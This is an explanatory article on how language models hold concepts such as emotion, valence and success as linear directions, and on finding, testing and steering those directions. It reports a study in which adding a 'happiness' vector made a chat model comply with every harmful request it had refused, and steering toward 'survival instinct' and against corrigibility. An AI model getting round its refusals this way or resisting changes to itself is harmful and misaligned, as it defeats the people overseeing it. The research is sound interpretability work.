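# Emotion, valence and success-failure directions in language models

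## How a language model can hold a concept as a direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, and some human concepts correspond to a consistent direction of change in those values. For example, the values shift together in one direction as a text becomes more positive. A researcher who knows that direction can measure how far the values have moved along it, and can also push them along it while the model runs to see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers have reported such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, the refusal of harmful requests, and emotions such as desperation and calm. In 2026, two groups also reported directions that track how well things are going for the model's current goal.

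Researchers can find a direction fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell what it measures. Comparing happy texts with sad ones will give a direction that separates those texts, but perhaps only because the sad ones mention hospitals more often, in which case a researcher who names the direction "sadness" has mislabeled it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, a small network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

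Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each part reads the current vector and adds its own result back:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In most work on concept directions, it is the residual stream at that layer and token. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the more probable that token is as the next one.

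The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, so a researcher can often read at layer 20 what layer 12 added. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no special reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean something by itself. If the residual stream holds a concept in a simple form, it is more likely to be in a direction that combines many of the numbers than in any one of them.

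### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig studied word vectors, a technique that gives every word one fixed vector, and found that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen":

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

On this evidence, gender is a direction in the space of words, but the pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

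Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its modern form. In a linear representation each feature i (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") has its own direction Wᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. Their main reason for expecting this is economy. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. The claim that models represent concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis.

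The idea that a language model holds a concept as a direction is loose enough to cover several claims. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch found three in the literature. The subspace reading is that pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, all differ along the same line. The measurement reading is that a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) can read the concept's value. The intervention reading is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, these readings are connected. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds between the two are a linear function of the model's final vector, with coefficients given by the king/queen direction. Adding a matching direction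 to the final vector raises the odds of "queen" without changing the odds of, say, French over English.

The proofs concern the last layer, just before the model picks a word. Most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but they can't refute the weak one because its defenders can always reply that the failed feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

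Whether a linear probe finds a concept can also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a 2023 experiment that the survey describes, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling "black stone" from "white stone", but 99% accurate at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stone was on each square rather than by colour, which a human would try first.

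The best-known counterexamples are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it. To test whether models compute with the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day.

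In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the weekday ring in equal steps. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the ring were seven separate states with little between them. A researcher can fit a smooth curve or a straight line through a few points even if the model doesn't use the positions between them.

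### Projection, cosine and chance

Two quantities do most of the work in this field. Both start from the dot product h · v, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Write |v| for the length of v. The projection of an activation h on a direction v is

projection = (h · v) / |v|

and it gives how far the activation extends along the direction. Researchers use it as the reading of the concept. Since activations have a large common part that has nothing to do with any one concept, some subtract the average activation first, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, do. A reading of zero then means "typical".

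Cosine similarity divides by both lengths, so that only the angle is left:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle, or orthogonal) to −1 (opposite directions). Researchers use it mainly to compare two directions, such as to check whether the "truth" direction is close to the "confidence" direction.

Intuition from ordinary space misleads here. In three dimensions, two directions picked at random have a cosine beyond ±0.3 seven times out of ten. In d dimensions the cosine of a random pair is a sum of d small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of

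1 / √d

Models with around eight billion parameters commonly have d = 4,096, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about nineteen standard deviations above the mean of zero expected by chance.

The same geometry explains how a model could hold more concepts than it has dimensions. In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with d. By a standard bound, one can draw about 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and expect the cosine similarity of every pair to stay within ±0.1. If the limit is ±0.2, the number exceeds 10¹⁷. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. When one feature is active, the projections on many others also shift slightly, so a small non-zero projection may be only interference.

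So a cosine of 0.3 can matter, but two directions with that cosine are still far from identical. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so 91% of each direction, by squared length, is perpendicular to the other. Pushing a model's activations ten units along one direction also moves them three units along the other.

The chance level of 0.016 also assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, which isn't true of directions taken from a real model. If they all fall within about a hundred dimensions that the model uses heavily, the standard deviation of chance cosines rises to about 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 is only three standard deviations from zero. It is fairer to compare that cosine with the cosines between other directions that researchers extract from the same model by the same method.

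A low cosine is also weak evidence that a model separates two concepts. Gupta and colleagues report that the main axis for clock time in Llama-3.1-8B is at 88° to the plane of the weekdays, but a random direction would be at nearly the same angle. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier finding that independent concepts are orthogonal, since random "concepts" are nearly orthogonal too.

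Park and colleagues point out that training does not determine which angles between directions are the right ones. Stretching the final layer's space, unlike rotating it, changes the cosines, but every prediction stays the same if the output vectors are adjusted to compensate. They propose a different inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles), chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Most work on concept directions still uses the ordinary formula, which is defensible for comparisons within one model but less so for reading much into a cosine's exact value.

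### What it takes to show that a direction means something

A researcher who calls a direction "the direction for concept C" may be making any of at least three claims, and papers often switch between them without saying so.

The weakest claim is that C can be decoded, meaning that a linear formula can predict from the activations whether C is present. The evidence is the formula's accuracy on examples that weren't used to find the direction, preferably examples of a different kind. Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that anything in the model depends on it. For example, Engels and colleagues found well-ordered circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2, yet it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, while Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125.

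Only an intervention can support the stronger claim that the model uses the information. The researcher changes the activation along the direction, either by adding the direction while the model runs (steering) or by removing it, and checks that the output changes as it would if C itself had changed. A control is also needed to show that an equally large change in a random direction does not have the same effect.

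The weekday ring shows that information can be decoded from one part of a model's representation even if the model doesn't use it there. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" sits slightly towards Tuesday on the ring, which suggested that the ring also encodes the time of day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but it was at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. When they steered the model along the ring in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour barely changed. A push of the same size along the part of the difference between early and late that lies off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model apparently uses information from outside the ring to predict the time.

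The strongest claim, that the direction mainly encodes C, does not follow from the other two. Park and colleagues give an example in which the French texts in a dataset are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French can also learn something about men. The probe's direction will still detect French, and steering along it may well produce French. It can therefore pass a decoding test and an intervention test even though calling it a "French" direction is partly wrong.

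The strongest claim needs evidence against rival explanations. The researcher has to find or write cases where C occurs without the concepts likely to accompany it, and cases where they occur without C (French texts about women, English texts about men), then see which of them the projection follows. Gupta and colleagues ran such a check on the weekday ring. The phrase "very rainy" moved the days about as far as the time phrases did, so it is unclear whether the small shifts represent the time of day at all. This third claim is always provisional because no list of rival explanations is ever complete.

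### Valence, arousal and success

The properties most likely to accompany any emotion concept are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Psychologists already use both to describe affective states. In 1980 James Russell proposed the circumplex model of affect, in which people's emotion concepts lie roughly on a circle with valence and arousal as its axes. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and relief is pleasant and low in arousal.

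Russell later distinguished emotions from core affect, the continuous background of valence and arousal from which they arise. In Sun and colleagues' summary, a person has an emotion when they attribute core affect to a cause and label it with a category from their culture. For example, a pleasant, high-arousal state becomes surprise or excitement once the person attributes it to an unexpected gift. The circle therefore misses some differences between emotions. Fear and anger sit close together on it, although they lead people to act quite differently. Its axes are also not wholly independent in language, since people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. Language model researchers apply the terms valence and arousal to texts as well as states, and finding a valence direction in a model does not show whether the model feels anything.

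A success-failure direction separates "this is going well for the goal" from "this is going badly". Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found one by training models in a maze with rewards and punishments, and named it the functional welfare axis. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found another in Qwen3-8B without training the model, using conversations in which a player works out a hidden rule. Both directions might only track sentiment, emotion or confidence. In the human writing that models learn from, success comes with positive words and pleasant emotions, and people who are succeeding tend to sound sure of themselves, so a direction that tracked only one of these would still separate most successes from most failures. Less common cases, such as a cheerful message reporting that the program still crashes or a correct answer that the model gives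 with little confidence, could show whether a direction tracks success itself.

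## Finding and reading a direction with representation engineering

Most methods for finding a concept's direction belong to representation engineering, an approach that Zou, Phan and colleagues named and set out in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They call it top-down because it starts from a concept such as honesty and looks for it in the activations as a whole, setting aside how the network computes it, much as a biologist can study animals without first reducing them to chemistry. The main alternative, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse engineer a network from its neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues argue that circuits take a lot of manual work to find, and that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain by circuits alone.

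A limitation of this approach is that the calculation returns a direction for whatever concept and examples the researcher chose in advance, even if the model doesn't use that concept.

Zou and colleagues divide representation engineering into reading, which finds a direction and measures activations along it, and control, which uses the direction to change the model's behaviour. They warn that a direction may work well for reading a concept but not for controlling it.

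### The reading procedure

They call their reading procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. For happiness it goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect short texts that differ in how happy they are, and group them into pairs.
2. Put each text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it, and that breaks off after "The amount of happiness is".
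3. Run the model and record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to supply the amount.
4. Subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and scale the differences to a common length.
5. Find the first principal component of these differences, which is the line along which they vary most. This is the "reading vector".
6. Use labelled examples to decide which end of the line means "more happiness", since the calculation doesn't determine the sign.
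7. Score new texts by the dot product of their activations with the vector, and check the scores against labels that played no part in finding it.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to find a direction. Accuracy on test data ranged from 72.5% (for how much power a scenario involves) to 92.6% (for which of two events is more probable). Zou and colleagues use some labels to set the direction's sign and pick the layer, but they call the method unsupervised because the pairs themselves can be random and unlabelled.

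When Zou and colleagues fed in the texts without the template, accuracy on their utility task (which of two situations is better) fell sharply. The template also affects what the direction means. A model about to complete "The amount of happiness is" has to assess the text, so the direction may encode only that assessment and nothing about the model's own state. To study something the model does, such as lying, Zou and colleagues instead gave it the same text twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and recorded activations throughout the response.

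That design has its own problem, which Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. A model told to be honest might represent "the human wants me to be honest" instead of "I will be honest", and either would separate the two sets of activations.

### Six emotions in a 2023 model

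Zou and colleagues also applied the procedure to the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They had GPT-4 write over 1,200 short scenarios that evoke one of these emotions without naming it, such as "Finding a worm in your apple" for disgust and "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway" for anger. They ran the scenarios through LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The points formed six clusters over successive layers. Scenarios with mixed emotions, such as clearing out a workspace for retirement, formed separate clusters.

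The clusters may partly reflect subject matter, since a plot can't show whether the disgust cluster is about disgust or about spoiled food.

Zou and colleagues then extracted a reading vector for each emotion and added it to the model's activations while it chatted, which changed the tone of its replies. The model refused every request in a set of harmful instructions, both without steering and with the sadness vector added, but complied with all of them when they added the happiness vector. They compared this to psychological findings that people in a good mood are more likely to do what someone asks.

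Wehner and colleagues cite the same result as an example of steering that fails to isolate a concept. Mood may influence compliance in the model, as it does in people, or the "happiness" vector may also contain something like eagerness to help. The sadness condition rules out the possibility that steering with any vector would break the refusals, but three conditions are too few to tell which explanation is right. Zou and colleagues also concluded that the model tracks its own emotional responses. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because the vectors came from the model's reading of scenarios.

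### Three ways to calculate a direction

The principal component in step 5 is one option among several. The simplest alternative, and now the most common, is the difference in means:

v = (average of h over positive examples) − (average of h over negative examples)

where h is an activation. If the examples come in pairs, this equals the average of the differences within pairs. It is also the single vector that best carries the negative examples onto their positive partners, in the sense that it leaves the smallest total squared distance between them.

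The "negative" examples don't have to be opposites of the "positive" ones. Sun and colleagues subtract the average over neutral texts from the average for each emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the average over all the emotions they study. An "anger" vector measured against neutral text includes whatever all emotional texts have in common, while one measured against the average over all the emotions mostly leaves that out.

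Principal component analysis (PCA) works on the differences d₁, d₂, … within pairs. It chooses the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + …

after first subtracting the average difference. That subtraction is a trap. If every difference runs from negative to positive, the average difference is the very thing the researcher is looking for, and PCA discards it. Random pairing avoids this because about half of the differences run each way. Where the order within pairs is fixed, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference. PCA then finds the concept if the concept is what varies most within pairs, and otherwise it finds whatever does.

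Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. It models the probability that an example is positive as

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and chooses the vector w and the number b that make the correct labels most probable. The direction is w. What counts here is how reliably a direction separates the labels, and the size of the gap matters only relative to the noise. If both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much the activations vary in every direction), the best w is proportional to

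Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means)

The probe and the difference in means give the same direction if the activations vary equally in all directions. If the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, the probe gives less weight to the noisy ones. It may also give weight to a feature unrelated to the concept because that feature helps cancel noise.

### An example with text length

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, with emotion on axis 1 and text length on axis 2. Two positive texts lie at (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two negative texts at (1, 0) and (1, 2). The positive texts average (4, 3) and the negative ones (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 2). Because the positive texts happened to be longer on average, the "emotion" direction also partly represents length.

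Now take two new texts, a long neutral one at (2, 5) and a short positive one at (4, 1). The length of (3, 2) is √13, or about 3.61, so their projections are

long neutral text: (3 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 3.61 = 4.4

short positive text: (3 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 3.61 = 3.9

The neutral text gets the higher emotion score. Both scores are above 3.2, the midpoint between the two groups, so a classifier with its threshold there would label both texts positive. If the researcher removes the length axis from the direction, (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). The neutral text then scores 2 and the positive text scores 4.

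The other methods produce different directions from the same four texts. With very light regularisation (a penalty on large weights), logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the groups. Here that direction is (1, 0), which is pure emotion. This is partly luck, since the probe would have picked up length instead if length had separated the groups more widely.

The direction PCA finds depends on how the texts are paired. In a large dataset made of copies of these texts, with half of the differences flipped, PCA on the unscaled differences gives a direction with 0.62 units of length per unit of emotion if (3, 2) is paired with (1, 0), and 0.88 if (3, 2) is paired with (1, 2). The difference in means gives 0.67 with either pairing. With the second pairing, a researcher who forgot to flip half of the differences would get the direction (1, 2), which is mostly length.

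Pairing texts of equal length would have prevented the problem. The texts at (3, 2) and (1, 2) are equally long, so their difference, (2, 0), has no length component. Wehner and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that differ only in the concept, where researchers can get them. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies this idea to 1,036 concepts, pairing stories about each concept with stories about its antagonist.

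Another remedy is to label the confound. *ConceptBasis* (2026) estimates all its directions in one regression on all the concept labels, so each direction captures the effect of its own concept with the others held constant. In the example, a regression on both emotion and length also gives (2, 0) for emotion. However, this method only controls for labeled concepts.

### Which method works best

Zou and colleagues compared five methods on the utility task. They used each method's direction to classify new scenarios and to steer the model's continuations, then removed it to see whether accuracy fell. Logistic regression classified best, but steering with its direction changed the text little or not at all. The difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate" did well at classifying and steering, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the model's activations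 must also carry the information elsewhere. The difference in means did best across the three tests, and PCA and a clustering method also did well on all three.

These directions may not represent utility, though. The template was about "the happiness in the following scenario", and a sentiment classifier evaluated the steered text, so a direction for pleasantness would have passed the same tests.

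Later comparisons also favour the difference in means. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that tested it against other methods, and it performed best in six. Probe weights tended to come next, and PCA did worse.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gave a similar result for detecting concepts. Its main dataset has positive and negative examples for 500 concrete topics. The difference in means was the best detector, according to the summary in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), but it steered less well than prompting or fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, did worse than the difference in means at both detection and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) have since closed much of the steering gap by choosing and labelling the autoencoder's features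 more carefully.

AxBench's concepts are concrete topics, which usually show in a text's vocabulary. Valence is harder to identify from vocabulary, and success is harder still because it depends on what the person is trying to do. For example, "the program crashed again" is bad news for a programmer but good news for someone trying to reproduce a bug. A method that detects topics well won't necessarily tell these two cases apart.

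### Safeguards against a misleading direction

A high accuracy can come from overfitting, a confound such as length, or trying many options and reporting the best, and researchers have a separate check for each.

Overfitting is a serious risk because activations have so many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, even with arbitrary labels. Accuracy on the examples used to fit the probe therefore means almost nothing. One check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the test is leaking information. Shuffling does not catch confounds such as text length, because it breaks the labels' link to text length as well as their link to emotion.

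To catch confounds such as the hospitals in sad stories, researchers hold out whole topics, such as football or tax returns, and test the direction on stories about them. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for every emotion on the same 100 topics. They then checked the directions on quite different kinds of documents. They also wrote prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller the user reports taking. The situation goes from harmless to dangerous while the words stay nearly the same, so the activation along a direction that only tracked alarming vocabulary would hardly change.

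A further step is to remove the main components of neutral text. In the two-dimensional example, the researcher knew which axis was length, but in a real model nobody does. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components u₁, u₂, … that together explained half of the variance there. They then subtracted these from each emotion direction:

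v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

Removing the directions along which neutral text varies most assumes that this variation, such as in length, format or topic, is probably not emotional. The step misses any confound that rarely occurs in neutral text. For example, if no neutral transcript mentions a hospital, the hospital component of the sadness direction remains. The step may also remove some emotional content, since neutral conversations can still vary in warmth or urgency. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced token-to-token noise, that their qualitative findings held without it, and that some confounds probably remained.

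Sun and colleagues steered with nine random directions as a baseline, some inside the plane spanned by their valence and arousal axes and some outside it, and found no systematic effect on behaviour. For reading, a difference in means computed with shuffled labels is a better baseline than a random vector, because it lies within the dimensions that the model's activations occupy.

The last check is to choose the layer before seeing the test results. On a test of truthful question answering, Zou and colleagues reported accuracy for the layer chosen on separate validation examples and for the layer that did best on the test itself. Across nine combinations of model and training examples, accuracy was 0.2 to 10 percentage points higher when the layer was chosen by its test results. The largest increase was from 54.2% to 64.2%.

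Reporting only the best layer inflates accuracy more when the test is small. Zou and colleagues also looked for emotions in CLIP, a model that links images with text, and reported the accuracy of the best of its 12 layers. For disgust in cartoon faces, that layer was 60.9% accurate on 128 images. If half the images showed disgust, guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the best of 12 independent sets of guesses would average about 57%. The reported accuracy is therefore about 4 points above what chance would produce, rather than 11.

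### Criticism of the readings

These checks can't make up for a badly chosen contrast. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) needed examples of poor reasoning to find a direction for good reasoning. Asking the model for wrong answers worked badly, perhaps because producing a wrong answer on request takes good reasoning. One of the contrasts they used instead was strings of 75 random characters. They found this better than no contrast, but a direction that separates solved problems from gibberish could represent many things besides reasoning, such as whether the text is in English.

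Wehner and colleagues say the general difficulty is that there is no ground truth to check an extracted direction against, because nobody knows independently how a model represents a concept. They add that a failed search doesn't prove the concept has no direction, because a different method or dataset might have found one. Published results probably also make the methods look better than they are, since most comparisons come from people proposing a new method and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

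Without a ground truth, researchers can still measure more than accuracy. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes four measures for a direction, or for a subspace made of several. Retention is how much of the concept a researcher can decode from the subspace, and leakage is how much remains decodable outside it. Purity is how little the subspace reveals about other concepts, and interference is how much those concepts change when someone manipulates the subspace. In the example with text length, the direction (3, 2) has high retention because it separates all four original texts, but low purity because a reading along it also depends on length. Reports of a new direction usually give a figure for retention but often omit the other three.

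More basically, a direction may capture nothing beyond the words in the text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tests this in mathematics, where the definition of one concept includes others, forming a network to compare the vectors against. The concept vectors reflected part of this network, but simple word statistics from the same texts captured that part equally well. The models represented more about the concepts than the vectors did. Emotion words have no such network of definitions, but a valence direction can still be compared with word statistics. If a count of happy and sad words predicts the labels as well as the direction does, then the direction's accuracy on those labels is not evidence that it represents more than vocabulary.

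The same paper concluded that steering is at best a weak validation of a direction. A direction that makes the model write about a concept presumably has something to do with that concept, but the paper's mathematical vectors had this effect only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

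## Steering a model along a direction, and how reliable it is

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations, or by ablation, which removes the part of the activations that lies along it.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Write h for an activation and v for the direction, scaled to length 1. Then

steering: h′ = h + αv

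ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

h · v is the activation's projection on v, or its coordinate along v, and α is the size of the push. Papers often express α as a fraction of the residual stream's usual norm at that layer, called the steering strength.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and coordinate −2 on v. Steering at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the coordinate, making it +3. Ablation sets the coordinate to 0. Neither changes the part of the activation perpendicular to v, and both keep the activation's length within 0.03 of 100.

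An activation that started at +4 would end at +9 after the same steering, but still at 0 after ablation. Addition shifts the activation by the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can leave a model in quite different states. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as a major limitation.

Ablation sets every activation's coordinate along v to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If texts without the concept average −10 along v, ablation moves them an average of 10 units towards the concept, twice as far as the steering did. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that sets the coordinate to the average of the negative examples instead. Later layers can also add the concept back into the residual stream, so the paper's standard version of ablation removes the direction at every layer.

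If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is enough to cause it, at least in the contexts tested. If ablating the direction stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on something along that direction. If ablating it leaves the behaviour intact, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds of questions

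In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations near the start of a different prompt. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

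Adding a vector for weddings produced wedding-related words in over 90% of continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. When the task was to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, LLaMA-3-8B succeeded 67% of the time with steering and 42% without. The steered reviews were 1.5 to 3 times less fluent, measured by how well another model could predict the text. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs of prompts until they found ones that worked, and they include examples of vectors that failed.

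A single pair of prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged the differences in activations over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and only the final answer letter differs. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answering "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept such changes. If the answer that shows the intended behaviour is A about as often as B, the effect of the letter itself should average out.

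The researchers made vectors for seven behaviours and tested each on 50 new questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For survival instinct, the figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, the probability fell from 0.63 both with the vector added (0.60) and with it subtracted (0.56).

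Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did little harm to general knowledge. The average probability of a correct answer on a standard test was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. However, each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which should make the model more factual, lowered this probability to 0.57, removing nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

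### Layer, position and strength

Steering a model requires choosing which layer to steer and how strongly. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, positive and negative examples of refusal began to form separate clusters only at layer 10. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

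Token position varies more between papers. Turner and colleagues added their vectors at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's prompt. Other researchers intervene only at the last token. Adding a vector at every token of a long reply is a much larger intervention than adding it once, even with the same coefficient.

The same coefficient means different things in different papers, because they build and scale their vectors differently. In activation addition, the coefficient multiplies the difference between two particular prompts, and Turner and colleagues usually searched values from 3 to 20. Panickssery and colleagues multiply an average difference, rescaled so that all behaviours have vectors of equal length, and mostly use coefficients of 1 and −1. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scales each vector to length 1,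 then multiplies it by the concept's largest reading in a dataset and by a further factor.

Giving steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length makes strengths only partly comparable across papers. The stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth, so a push of 5 units has a strength of 0.05 at a layer where the usual length is 100, but 0.0125 where it is 400. The fraction also doesn't account for how widely the concept normally varies. A push of 5 is larger than the whole gap between calm and desperate texts if they average −2 and +2 on the direction, but only an eighth of the gap if they average −20 and +20. A reader would need to know this gap as well as the layer and the tokens steered.

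### How often steering works

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer matching the target behaviour at seven multipliers of the steering vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line. A positive slope means steering works as intended. The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets nearly half of the questions had negative slopes, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

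Some of this variation came from the multiple-choice format. Steering worked better on a corrigibility dataset when the answer matching the target behavior was labelled B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was labelled A. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters in the data used to make the vectors, so balancing alone does not remove the bias.

They also extracted vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them after changing the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to work well in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though their effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback, since people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model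 wouldn't otherwise show.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average effect of steering was positive for all seven ways of writing the training prompts. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test questions. This share ranged from 3% in the best of 36 datasets to 50% in the worst. An average can hide this, since shifts of +3, +1 and −1 on three questions average +1 even though one is in the wrong direction.

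Steering vectors for the same behaviour, made with different prompt types, had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with one prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between prompt types. Several quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so successful steering doesn't establish that a researcher has found the only direction for it.

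Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict success. Steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point the same way, and when the positive and negative examples overlap little along the vector. They measure the overlap with the discriminability index,

d′ = (mean of positives − mean of negatives) / (standard deviation within the groups)

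so a higher d′ means less overlap. A researcher can compute both properties before steering anything.

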